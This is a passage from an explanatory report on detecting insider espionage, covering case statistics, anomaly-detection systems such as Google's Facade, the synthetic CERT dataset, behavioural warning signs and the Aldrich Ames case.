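| Kept it at home or in another unauthorised place | 65 |
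| Handled it on unapproved equipment | 29 |
| Made an improper effort to obtain or view information beyond their need to know | 27 |
| Viewed or downloaded such information from a secure system | 10 |
| Copied it in a way meant to hide its classification markings | 9 |
| Remained careless with it after managers had counselled them | 4 |

The most frequently recorded behaviors are mostly part of the crime itself. Seeking information outside the job might give an earlier warning, but only 27 people (33%) are known to have done it. Most of the others presumably took information they could already access through their work. In the 23 cases where Jaros and colleagues could compare the person's clearance with the material taken, no one had taken anything classified above their clearance.

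Long-standing carelessness was even rarer. The true figure is probably higher than four, but the count does not support the idea that careless employees become spies.

A warning sign that appears only after the crime has begun can still limit the damage. Of the 79 offenders whose active periods Jaros and colleagues could date, 47 were active for more than two years. Catching one of these 47 with the first stolen file could have prevented most of the losses.

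### How the material left the building

The method of removing information is known for 45 of the 83 people. Seventeen hid material in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag, and seven hid it on their bodies. Four misused courier cards, which authorise the holder to carry classified papers. Ten used email or fax, and ten memorised information and carried nothing out. A few used more than one method, so at most 28 of the 45 (62%) carried material out by hand.

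Brian Regan, arrested in 2001, took more than 20,000 pages out in his gym bag. In 1985, an official commission had recommended making all bags subject to search at the entrances to Defense Department sites. The department did not do this, presumably because it was impractical with more than 25,000 people entering and leaving the Pentagon every day. Jaros and colleagues suggest random inspections instead, and fewer places where staff can print sensitive files.

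The cases go back to the 1980s, when most secrets were on paper. Spies have probably shifted towards electronic copying since then, as engineers at technology firms have. But computer records cannot show what someone has memorised, and they may show that a document was printed without showing where it went.

### Pollard and Whitworth

Colleagues can see some of what computer monitoring misses, but they have to interpret it. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) describes two Navy cases that turned out very differently.

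Jonathan Pollard, an intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, requested so many Top Secret documents that logging them became a burden on the clerk. His supervisor had also caught him lying about his dealings with another agency, and his work was late. The supervisor thought Pollard was a bad employee and decided to get rid of him, but did not suspect a security problem. Then a co-worker reported seeing Pollard leave late on a Friday afternoon with a package of Top Secret material and get into a car with his wife. Investigators found that he had regularly been removing large quantities of highly classified documents.

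Jerry Whitworth belonged to John Walker's spy ring. His colleagues saw him monitoring and copying a sensitive communications line without authorisation. They also saw classified papers in his personal locker and knew he took classified material home. They assumed he was trying to keep his work up to date, and none of them reported him before his arrest.

Whitworth's colleagues arguably had more evidence than Pollard's did. But Whitworth was copying material related to his own work, which can look like diligence, while it is hard to think of a good reason for Pollard to put a package of Top Secret papers in the family car. Pollard's requests could also be explained innocently, and his supervisor saw them as one more fault in a poor worker.

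Colleagues can avoid some of this guesswork by relying on handling rules. Whitworth was not allowed to copy the line or take the papers home for any reason, so a colleague could have reported either breach without accusing him of spying.

### How monitoring turns logs into alerts

User activity monitoring means recording and reviewing what employees do on an organisation's computers. The simplest kind raises an alert whenever someone breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on plugging in private USB drives. Rules work well against known methods of theft, but they miss a theft that uses only permitted actions.

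Anomaly detection is meant to fill that gap. The Department of Defense's *Countering Espionage, International Terrorism, and the Counterintelligence (CI) Insider Threat* (2012) defines it as comparing behaviour deemed normal with other observed events to find significant deviations. A basic system works like this:

1. It collects logs of events such as logins, files opened, pages printed and emails sent.
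2. It calculates a baseline, meaning what is normal for each person or for a group of people with similar jobs.
3. It scores new activity by how far it departs from the baseline.
4. It raises an alert when the score passes a threshold, or sends the highest scores each day to an analyst.
5. The analyst looks for an innocent explanation and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator.

Suppose an engineer opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of day-to-day variation) of 10. One day she opens 90. Her score is (90 − 40) ÷ 10 = 5, which triggers an alert if the threshold is 4. If her whole team was preparing a product release and opened about 90 files each that day, a comparison with her peers would show nothing unusual.

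A personal baseline may flag an honest employee who has just changed jobs and miss one who has stolen files every week for years, because the theft looks normal for that person. A peer baseline can catch the long-standing thief, but it may also keep flagging the one person in a department whose job is different.

Lowering the threshold for flagging unusual access catches more spies but also flags more innocent people. Because spies are so rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than analysts can review.

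Under the Pentagon's 2012 instruction, the department's branches report anomalies to the Defense Intelligence Agency within five working days. The agency refers only those that merit investigation to the FBI or to military counterintelligence. If the agency finds no foreign connection, the information goes to ordinary law enforcement.

### A system tested on real company logs

Counting the files an employee opens cannot reveal the theft of one important document. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a system that Google has used since 2018 to try to detect such thefts by judging each access separately.

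Facade compares the people who have opened a document before with the employee's work connections, which it infers from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets. Neural networks turn each into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists is the suspicion score. The system does not use personal accounts, private meetings or the contents of documents.

Real attacks are too rare to train on, so Kantchelian and colleagues use a year of ordinary records and assume that nearly all of them are honest. They pair each access with the employee who made it as an example of normal behaviour, then with other employees chosen at random as artificial examples of abnormal behaviour. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained this way ranks accesses by a ratio called lift:

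lift = P(access | this employee's working context) ÷ P(access)

The lower the lift, the more suspicious the access. Suppose a chip design accounts for one in 100,000 of all accesses in the company. If it accounts for one in 1,000 accesses by people who work with the chip team, the lift is 100 and an access by one of them looks normal. If it accounts for one in 10 million accesses by the advertising staff, the lift is 0.01 and an access by one of them looks suspicious. Opening a document that few people open is therefore not suspicious in itself.

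The system then discards an unusual access if several people with similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. It groups each person's remaining actions from the past week by similarity and adds up the highest score in each group. Someone who does several different unusual things therefore ranks above someone who repeats one many times.

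To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Their targets included an unreleased device and AI research such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). They used their own accounts and took nothing out of the company. With analysts reviewing ten people a day, Facade found three or four of the 15 (20% to 27%). This assumes the analysts recognised every attacker they reviewed, so the rate in practice could be lower.

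The paper's summary gives a much more impressive figure, a false-positive rate "as low as 0.0003%" for single events. But Google logs about 10 billion events a year after removing duplicates, or 27 million a day. At 0.0003%, analysts would still have to read about 80 events a day, and they would find only the most conspicuous of the roughly 1,000 attack events. To find events from three of the four groups of targets, they would have to check one event in 10,000, or about 2,700 a day, which Kantchelian and colleagues consider too expensive.

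### Simulated employees

Few companies let researchers study their logs, so most published detectors use Carnegie Mellon University's CERT dataset, which *User-Based Sequential Modeling* and other papers describe as synthetic.

The popular release 4.2 covers 17 months of activity by 1,000 invented employees, 70 of them malicious, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) notes that those 70 follow only three scripts, with 30, 30 and 10 people in each. A detector trained on some of them may do well on the others just by recognising a script it has already seen.

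*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested detectors on CERT data and on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where security testers had staged attacks. The table shows those results next to Google's.

| Test | Everyday activity | Attacks | Hit rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Real, over 100,000 employees | Staged by volunteers | 20–27% | About 10 |
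| Canale, CERT, many alerts allowed | Simulated, 1,000 employees | Scripted | 89% | 291 |
| Canale, CERT, few alerts allowed | Simulated, 1,000 employees | Scripted | About half | 1.5–5.4 |
| Canale, Los Alamos | Real logins | Staged by testers | Almost none | Up to 10 |

The CERT results look weaker once the size of the workforce is considered. Even with few alerts allowed, the detectors produced 15 to 54 times as many false alarms per employee as Google's system. The use of real data does not fully explain the poor result at Los Alamos, where the detectors also had only one type of log and no tables linking people to their devices.

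Other recent CERT results need similar care. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports cutting false alarms from about 80 a day to 6, but it wrongly calls CERT a real enterprise dataset. One of its comparison methods produced only 0.42 false alarms a day but detected almost no insiders. The framework's most precise version was right about fewer than one in four of the days it flagged, even though 1.26% of employee-days in the data were malicious, surely far more than in any normal company.

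CERT probably makes detection too easy because its honest employees are too predictable. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that five security experts gave CERT's logs an average realism rating of 1.78 out of 5. Many of CERT's emails are meaningless strings of words. The paper also compares four detectors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the hit rate with the share of alerts that are correct. The detectors scored 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT but only 0.69 to 0.82 on richer logs that Yu and colleagues generated with AI agents. Three of the four, when trained on CERT and tested on the new logs, flagged everything as an attack. The new logs are simulated too, so this shows that CERT results do not transfer well, but not how the detectors would perform in a real company.

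### Spies who take what they work with

Google's test is more realistic than CERT, but it favoured the detector because the volunteers were told to look outside their own work. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade is unsuitable for catching employees who take sensitive files directly relevant to their jobs, and Google uses other defences for that. Spies who take such files could be the more common kind, since only 27 of the 83 offenders in the 2019 study are known to have sought information beyond their need to know.

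The system can also learn to treat long-running theft as normal. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding the volunteers' attacks to the training data, labelled as honest work. Facade could still find some attack events among the top one in 100,000 when each appeared up to four times in the training data. With 256 or more copies, it did worse than chance. An employee who began stealing files before the monitoring started might therefore be harder to catch than one who began recently.

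## Changes in attitude, grievance and personal crisis

A colleague who sees a classified folder in a gym bag knows that it should not be there. No such rule helps a colleague judge someone who has become bitter, drinks more or has just left his wife. Popular accounts of spies often run four different things together:

- personality, meaning lasting traits such as self-importance or a habit of lying
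- crisis, meaning an event such as a divorce, a death in the family or a demotion
- grievance, meaning a belief that the employer has been unfair
- a visible change in behaviour, as when a punctual clerk starts missing meetings

A spy can show a change in attitude, a grievance or a personal crisis without the others. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) quotes Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee who did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer. He describes a crisis but no grudge against the Army. Robert Lee Johnson, the sergeant who crossed into East Berlin, had a grievance over promotion. Robert Hanssen's outward piety and conservatism suggested neither a crisis nor a grievance.

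Personality, crisis and grievance are risk factors, like debt. Only a change in behaviour might be a sign that spying is under way, and such changes usually have some other cause.

The official lists include little about changes in attitude, grievance or personal crisis. Directive 5240.06 has none of these in its foreign-intelligence table. The Adjudicative Guidelines cover some personality problems and some effects of a crisis, such as drinking, but have no heading for grievance, divorce or bereavement.

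### The critical-path model

Shaw and Sellers try to fit the pieces together in what they call the critical path. In their model, an employee moves towards a "hostile act" through four stages, in roughly this order:

1. **Predispositions** are what the person brings to the job. They include psychiatric conditions that affect judgement, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, and past contact with criminals or adversaries.
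2. **Stressors** are personal, professional or financial events that take effort to adjust to. Welcome events can count too.
3. **Concerning behaviours** are things that managers or colleagues could observe, such as arguments, lateness, security violations or unreported travel. A drinking problem is a predisposition if it came before the job and a concerning behaviour if it appears during it.
4. **A poor response by the organisation** makes matters worse. Managers may ignore the trouble, investigate it badly or dismiss the person in a humiliating way.

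The risk is supposed to grow as these factors accumulate. Very few employees have all of them, and good management can keep even those employees from harming the organization.

Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010, fits the model well. Before enlisting, she had psychological problems and ties to hackers. In the service, she received a reprimand for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility and reacted violently to a counselling session about her performance. The Army ignored her supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her.

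But Shaw and Sellers built the model from people who had already done harm, so such people would be expected to fit it. They also combine very different offenders. Their three worked examples are Manning; Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780; and Aaron Alexis, who shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013.

Some of the cited figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In an unpublished 2010 analysis, 92% of insiders had at least one negative event at work before giving a foreign government protected information. A poor performance review, a stressful workplace or a quarrel counted. Most honest employees have probably had at least one of these. If 80% have, the likelihood ratio is 92 ÷ 80, or 1.15, so such an event is almost no evidence that an employee is a spy.

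Shaw and Sellers also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Cases of offenders cannot establish this, because investigators who looked as closely at loyal employees' lives would find plenty of poor adjustment too.

The 2015 article does not report testing the model on people who did no harm, and Shaw and Sellers concede that the ability to predict such acts is "not well established". The model's developers have since run a pilot comparison, in which employees in good standing scored 14.8 on average, those referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders 51.7. The order is encouraging, but averages do not show how many loyal employees scored as high as an offender. Known offenders also tend to have much thicker files, which alone could raise their scores.

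PERSEREC regards the model as descriptive rather than predictive. For *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, PERSEREC researchers Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature and interviewed nine experts to decide whether the department should give all applicants psychological tests. They found solid evidence that traits such as narcissism and a lack of empathy are related to insider attacks, though much of the research consisted of case studies or looked back at people after the event. They advised against testing all applicants because it would be expensive, applicants would slant their answers, and it might hurt morale and recruitment.

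### What imprisoned spies told interviewers

The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), since declassified, summarises the project's early interviews with spies, all of them men and most of them volunteers.

The men recalled that when they began spying, they saw themselves as special, deserving and stuck in an unsatisfactory situation. Their options had seemed to narrow until spying looked reasonable. They considered it a victimless crime, and they took the ease of getting around security as proof that the information could not be very important. They felt remorse only after their arrest, mostly over their own stress and the pain to their families.

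Colleagues would have had trouble seeing that the men felt special, deserving and stuck, because the men kept their spying separate in their minds from their work, which they still thought valuable. Many honest employees also feel this way.

Almost all the men first thought of spying after they had reached a position of trust, so even a perfect check at hiring would have missed most of them. They also often told people close to them what they were doing. Jaros and colleagues found the same in their 83 cases, where 21 people (25%) had told someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler. Ten told friends, nine told colleagues, three told family members and three told people they knew online. Some told more than one group.

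An employee's confession to a friend that they are passing secrets to a foreign government is far stronger evidence of spying than a divorce is. Few loyal employees say such a thing, though some do as a boast or a joke.

The Slammer findings need some caution because prisoners have reasons to present themselves as cornered rather than greedy, and the interim report gives no counts. *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research* describes how MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, returned to the data in 2014 to test beliefs about spies that had until then rested on anecdotes and single cases. MITRE cut the 2,006 variables to 679 usable ones.

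### How many spies had a crisis

Jaros and colleagues found that a career setback contributed to the crime in 20 of their 83 cases (24%). Examples include a demotion, a revoked clearance and a refused request for leave. A relationship event such as divorce or adultery contributed in eight cases, and a personal loss such as a death or bankruptcy in four. Revenge was a motive for 13 people.

These figures depend on judgements about causes. The researchers counted a divorce only if it seemed to have helped the person decide to take the material, so more people may have been divorcing at the time than the figures show.

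They also counted 12 people (14%) with an alcohol problem under the Adjudicative Guidelines and 18 (22%) with a psychological condition. Aldrich Ames's drinking is the famous example. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 20 of 24 convicted spies (83%) had difficulties with alcohol. Thin press coverage of obscure spies probably explains much of the gap. The two estimates are too far apart to give a useful hit rate for drinking.

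Herbig looked for a two-stage pattern, in which a problem grows for months and then a further event, the trigger, leads the person to spy. For someone going through a costly divorce, the trigger might be another lawyer's bill. The table gives her counts for 209 offenders, some of whom appear in several rows.

| When | What the public record shows | People (of 209) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conflict at work or with another person | 16 | 8% |
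| Trigger | Immediate financial crisis | 16 | 8% |
| Trigger | Separation or divorce | 5 | 2% |
| Trigger | Threat to self or family | 2 | 1% |
| Six months before | Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Six months before | Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Six months before | Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Six months before | Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Six months before | Move to a new place | 13 | 6% |
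| Six months before | New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| Six months before | Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| Six months before | Diagnosis of terminal illness | 5 | 2% |
| Before spying only | Radically different behaviour | 7 | 3% |
| Before and during spying | Radically different behaviour | 9 | 4% |
| During spying only | Radically different behaviour | 13 | 6% |

Herbig writes that many cases support the two-stage account, but the table lists triggers for at most 39 people. For the other 170 or more, no trigger is recorded. Reporters may never have learned of one, or many people may drift into spying without one.

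Only 29 of the 209 spies (14%) reportedly behaved very differently at any stage, and only 16 did so before they began to spy. The true number is surely higher, because a change was counted only if somebody noticed it and told a reporter or a court. Still, these figures undermine the usual advice more than any others do. Awareness training tells staff to watch for changes in a colleague's behaviour, which the public record shows in only about one spy in seven.

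Personal crises such as divorce are weak evidence of spying, even when they are more common among spies. If 2% of honest employees separate or divorce in any six months, Herbig's figure of 9% for people about to spy is four and a half times as high. But in an organisation with 10,000 honest employees and one future spy, about 200 honest employees would be going through a break-up, and there would be a 91% chance that the future spy was not.

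### How often anger marks a risk

Anger at work is harder to measure than divorce, and the main attempt used email. Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013), in *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?*, took 994 random messages from the archive of Enron, the American energy company. Trained coders scored each message on two scales, one for negative feeling, including sarcasm and indirect protest, and one for signs of insider risk, such as threats, preparations, feelings of victimhood and conflict with a supervisor.

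Of the 994 messages, 222 (22%) contained some negative feeling, nearly always at a low level. Only 36 of those 222 (16%) also contained any sign of insider risk, and just two scored high for it. Every message with a risk sign was also negative in tone. Shaw and colleagues concluded that searching for negative feeling alone would produce a very high rate of false alarms.

Anger marks a real danger even less often than the 16% figure implies, because that figure measures the overlap between two scales. The study did not show that any of the 36 writers went on to do harm. Some overlap was inevitable, since blame and accusations count on both scales.

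In a better test of the risk scale, Shaw and colleagues used it to score several small groups of messages. The scale did not separate people who caused harm from people who were merely unhappy.

| Messages from | Average negativity | Average insider risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random Enron employees (994) | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| People who went on to commit insider attacks (10) | 47.68 | 17.93 |
| Complaining Enron employees with no known attack (13) | 79.64 | 26.79 |
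| Users of online forums about depression and anxiety, chosen as depressed (10) | 98.23 | 25.70 |

The harmless complainers scored higher for insider risk than the actual attackers. Greg Smith, who resigned from Goldman Sachs with a newspaper article attacking its ethics, scored 46, while Manning's messages to a hacker scored 34. With groups this small the difference could be chance, and the researchers had picked the complainers because they complained. But a company that monitored email for discontent would also pick out people who complain.

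The scales worked better for tracking one person over time. In 17 emails from a stalker to his victim, both scores peaked just before he attacked her car. This fits the idea that a change from someone's normal behaviour is a better warning sign than a general level of anger, but it is a single case and did not involve espionage.

Employees who keep quiet may be more dangerous than those who complain openly. Shaw and colleagues cite research on violence that contrasts "howlers", who threaten and complain, with "hunters", who plan without warning anyone. A spy has a stronger reason than a gunman to keep quiet, because he needs to keep his job. MITRE's *Sentiment Analysis Research* notes that established insider-risk programmes are not interested in general disgruntlement because it is not specific enough.

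### Help or suspicion

There is still good reason to pay attention to colleagues in trouble, because a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to an offer of help. Nearly all of the 200 people going through a break-up are loyal, but many would welcome leave or counselling. Help might also matter to the rare person who is starting to consider spying, if the Slammer interviewees were right that they had seen no other way out.

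Bad treatment can turn employees against their employer. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's computers several years later. He said that security staff had humiliated him. Jaros and colleagues recommend that managers who issue disciplinary notices learn to calm conflicts, and that the Defense Department study how to reintegrate employees after a demotion or suspension. Nobody has shown that such measures prevent espionage, but they would be worth having anyway.

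The objection to a programme meant to help employees is that it can end up punishing those who ask for help. On the risk scale that Shaw and colleagues used, a person's score rises with references to depression or addiction and, in some workplaces, with filing a complaint against a supervisor. An employee who reports a bully and sees a therapist could therefore look more dangerous than one who does neither. Dissent over safety at an AI lab could count against an employee in the same way.

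Employees who expect their personal troubles to count against them will hide them. The Adjudicative Guidelines forbid officials to draw a negative conclusion from mental health counselling alone, but this helps only employees who know the rule and trust it.

The objection is strong enough that employers should keep employee support separate from security. A supervisor can offer leave or counselling without opening a security file, and a counsellor should not have to contribute to a risk score. Security staff can then act on conduct, such as copying files without permission, whatever the person's mood.

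Employers can limit access without deciding whether anyone is a spy. After Manning's violent episode, the Army demoted her, planned to discharge her and took away her weapon, but let her keep her access to classified systems.

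## Aldrich Ames: many signs, seen separately

The CIA also left an officer with well-known problems in a sensitive job. Aldrich Ames worked for the agency for 31 years, mostly in the Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs agents abroad. From April 1985 until the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994, he sold secrets to Moscow for about $2.5 million. The Soviet Union executed ten of the agents he betrayed.

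The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) is the fullest public account of what Ames's colleagues saw. It draws on a longer classified inquiry by the CIA's inspector general. Ames showed nearly every sign discussed so far, and somebody noticed most of them. But the inspector general's staff interviewed more than 300 people after the arrest, when colleagues had good reason to remember his failings, so the signs may look clearer now than they did at the time.

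### Drinking and carelessness

At a Christmas party in 1973, Ames got so drunk that CIA security staff had to help him home. The following Christmas, a security officer found him drunk and in a compromising position with a female colleague. Each time, the Office of Security put a memo in his security file, but apparently nobody told his supervisors.

Ames's supervisors in Mexico City, where he served from 1981 to 1983, saw that he had a drinking problem. After he had a loud drunken argument with a Cuban official at an embassy reception, one supervisor spoke to him about it and another asked headquarters to have him assessed for alcohol abuse. He had one counselling session, where he denied having a problem, and his blood tests were normal. Nobody warned the managers of his next job, as head of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, where he could learn about nearly all of the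 CIA's Soviet agents.

Ames's drinking was worst in Rome, where he was posted from 1986 to 1989. One supervisor recalled him being drunk about three times a week. In 1987 he passed out in the street after a reception and woke up in hospital. His boss gave him a mild warning, put nothing on file, and later extended his posting by a year.

He was careless with secrets too. In 1975 or 1976 (the committee gives both dates), he left a briefcase on a New York subway train on his way to meet a Soviet agent. It contained papers that could have exposed the agent. The FBI got it back within hours from a Polish émigré who had found it. Ames received a verbal reprimand, but he never received an official one in his career. In October 1980 he left Top Secret communications equipment unsecured in his office.

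The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994) includes CIA inspector general Frederick Hitz's summary of why colleagues tolerated Ames's failings. Many did not think such failings very unusual in operations officers whose careers had stalled. They were probably right, and the incidents of the 1970s could not have been signs of spying, since they happened years before Ames thought of it. Those incidents were still good reasons to keep him away from the agency's most sensitive cases.

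### A foreign fiancée and a transfer that never happened

Late in 1982 Ames began a relationship with Maria del Rosario Casas Dupuy, the cultural attaché at the Colombian embassy in Mexico City and a paid CIA source. The agency's rules prohibited affairs with sources and required officers to report close relationships with foreigners. Several colleagues knew about the relationship, but no supervisor acted. Ames first reported it in November 1983 according to the committee's narrative, or in April 1984 according to its conclusions, so he was between one year and a year and a half late.

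Ames told the CIA in April 1984 that he meant to marry Rosario, which prompted the usual checks. In August she passed a polygraph test, which records bodily reactions such as sweating while an examiner asks questions. Investigators finished checking her background by 5 November and found nothing against her. The counterintelligence staff still advised moving Ames to a less sensitive job because he was marrying a foreigner. They gave this advice no later than February 1985, about two months before he approached the KGB.

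Ames stayed where he was. According to the committee's narrative, the head of the Directorate of Operations accepted the advice, but there is no record that anyone carried it out. Ames gave a different account in an August 1994 jail interview with Senator Dennis DeConcini, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published with its report. He said the directorate's head had overruled the advice because Ames was good at the job.

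A transfer would have caused little disruption and would not have required anyone to suspect him. Although it would not have protected every agent, because Ames remembered many cases and later wrote some of them down for the KGB, the worst material he handed over, in June 1985, came from his own desk. But many operations officers married foreigners, by Ames's account, and a rule that transferred all of them would have affected almost only loyal people.

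### Debts after the divorce

Ames separated from his first wife in October 1983. He agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and to take on $33,350 of credit card and other debts, about $46,000 in all. He believed the settlement might bankrupt him, and he first thought of selling secrets between December 1984 and February 1985. He later told DeConcini that it "was not a truly desperate situation" and that other people had probably been in worse trouble.

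His last background check was in February 1983, before the separation, so it could not have found these debts. At least one colleague knew he was short of money, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997). That knowledge became useful only years later, when the same colleague saw that he had become rich.

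### Meetings his managers had approved

From March 1984 Ames occasionally had lunch with Soviet embassy officials in Washington to judge whether the CIA could recruit them. His immediate supervisor, the CIA office in charge of such work and the FBI had agreed to these lunches. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the embassy and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer containing an offer of information for $50,000. A month later he collected the cash from Sergey Chuvakhin, the diplomat he was supposed to be cultivating. On 13 June he gave Chuvakhin between five and seven pounds of documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources.

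The warning sign was that by July 1985 Ames had stopped filing reports on the meetings. To an observer, the two men's lunches would have looked like part of his job. The FBI counted more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986 and asked the CIA two or three times where the reports were. In July 1986 CIA headquarters replied that there had been three brief contacts and that Ames would send details from Rome. He never did, and neither agency pressed the matter.

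Ames's reputation probably protected him here. He was always late with his accounts and reports, and the FBI assumed he was being slow again. Senior managers in his division said afterwards they had not known about the meetings and would have stopped them.

The same thing happened in Rome, where he openly met another Soviet official. One of his subordinates suspected that he was not reporting all the meetings. She searched the office database and concluded that she was right, but she did not tell any senior manager.

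### Money that everyone could see

Colleagues in Rome talked about Ames's spending, which one called "blatantly excessive". He and Rosario travelled around Europe and ran up telephone bills of $5,000 a month. The security officer in Rome raised Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there. But people believed Rosario came from a rich family, so the matter went no further and nobody recorded it in Ames's file.

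The couple returned to Washington in July 1989 and paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Ames, whose salary was under $70,000, also bought a Jaguar. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, more than four times his take-home pay of $336,000.

In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames and his wife, Rosario, well told the agency's Counterintelligence Center that Ames had had little money before his posting to Rome and now owned an expensive house. The warning was unusually well informed, because the employee also knew that Rosario's family was not wealthy and that the CIA had lost many Soviet agents in 1985 and 1986 whom Ames had known about.

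It took more than four years to get from this warning to an arrest.

| Date | Step | Months since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| January 1990 | Treasury tells the CIA of three large cash transactions | 2 |
| September 1990 | Investigator runs a credit check and finds nothing unusual | 10 |
| December 1990 | Investigator requests a new background check and polygraph | 13 |
| April 1991 | Security staff finish the background check; Ames passes the polygraph | 17 |
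| July 1991 | CIA officer in Bogotá reports on Rosario's family | 20 |
| June 1992 | CIA obtains detailed credit card records | 31 |
| August 1992 | Investigators match bank deposits to Soviet meetings | 33 |
| March 1993 | FBI assembles a team to investigate | 40 |
| February 1994 | FBI arrests Ames | 51 |

The Treasury's reply was a good lead. Banks had to report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and although Ames usually split his payments to stay below that, the reply listed two larger deposits. It also listed an exchange of Italian lire worth $22,107. The inquiry then stopped because the CIA had only one junior investigator on all such cases, and nobody took over his work when he left in January 1990 for a two-month training course. When he came back, his managers sent him abroad to follow other leads.

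Other delays were deliberate. Ames was due for a routine polygraph in 1991, and the investigators waited for it to avoid alarming him. They were also reluctant to ask for help from the FBI or even from the CIA's own finance office. The law already allowed the agency to request his bank records in 1989, but officials in the Office of Security later said they had not known this.

Meanwhile Ames kept his access. In October 1990 his division got rid of him, partly because of the suspicions, and he found a job in the Counterintelligence Center. There he could see data on nearly every US operation in which a controlled agent pretended to spy for the other side.

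### The story about Rosario's family

When investigators checked Rosario's background in 1984, some of her friends described her family as prominent and wealthy, and the CIA did no financial checks in Colombia. Ames built on this account, later telling colleagues that she had a share in an inheritance and a family business. Close friends heard that an uncle had bought the house to celebrate the birth of the couple's son. Ames also had a notarised letter drawn up to show that the money was a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked to see it.

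These versions conflict, and an investigator who had collected them might have become suspicious. Instead, the CIA asked an officer in Bogotá to look into the family. He had very little information to work from and reported on 31 July 1991 that they were well known and connected, financially stable, and had once donated land worth several million dollars. Ames told DeConcini that the family was upper-class but known for having no money, and that any of them would have said so. The colleague who gave the first warning could have told the investigators the same.

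An earlier case may have made the story easier to believe. In 1988 a CIA employee reported another officer in the same division for spending more than a salary could explain. That officer had access to some of the lost cases and a history of trouble with polygraphs. The investigator later assigned to Ames spent about a year on the case and found that the money came from an inheritance received by the officer's spouse.

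The investigators also learned that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards the Jaguar, which misled them into seeing the car as an ordinary purchase.

### Two polygraph tests

Ames took his first polygraph as a spy on 2 May 1986. He had not taken one in ten years, and he was frightened. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him, meaning tried to recruit him. Ames said that his work involved pitching Soviet officials and that he was worried about being pitched himself in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who looked at the charts in 1993 thought the examiner had never resolved this reaction, and they saw further signs of deception on the questions about disclosing secrets.

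The second test began on 12 April 1991. This time Ames reacted to a question about hidden contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped the test and told him to come back. He returned four days later and passed with a different examiner.

Security staff finished Ames's new background check on the day the test began, but nobody gave the results to the examiners. Colleagues interviewed for the check had mentioned his cash purchase of the house and spending that his salary could not explain. One had said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. The officer who assessed the check saw no counterintelligence concern in it.

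The examiners knew vaguely of a question about his wealth. Ames raised the subject himself before the test and said that the money came mainly from his mother-in-law. During the polygraph, the examiner asked only whether he was hiding financial *difficulties*. Ames was rich by then, so he could truthfully say no. The first examiner wrote afterwards that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

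The polygraph test did more harm than no test would have, because the result, together with the report from Bogotá, led investigators to put the Ames inquiry on hold in the autumn of 1991. His passing is evidence about this examination, but one case is not enough to judge how accurate polygraphs are in general.

### From lost agents to one name

The search that caught Ames began after the CIA started learning, in the autumn of 1985, that the Soviets were arresting its best sources one after another. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who fled to the Soviet Union that year, could have caused fewer than half of the more than 20 losses. Robert Hanssen at the FBI had betrayed some of the same people, though nobody suspected him then.

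The CIA was slow to believe that it had a traitor. In November 1985 its most senior counterintelligence officer told the Senate committee that "we have never found a real 'mole' in CIA". The agency tested its communications for leaks and looked for mistakes in each case. In October 1986 it set up a team of four to compare the lost cases, but the team drew up no formal list of suspects. The suspicion that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy then took up months of 1987. The KGB also planted false explanations to protect Ames.

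Real progress came in 1991, when two CIA officers and two people from the FBI formed a joint unit. It worked in this order:

1. By August 1991 the unit had listed 198 CIA employees who had access to the lost cases.
2. It picked out 29 of them for closer attention, including Ames.
3. It interviewed employees on the list, and one CIA member began a detailed chronology of Ames's activities.
4. In the spring of 1992 a manager ordered the investigator to finish the financial inquiry from 1989.
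5. In August the CIA member compared the chronology with Ames's bank records.

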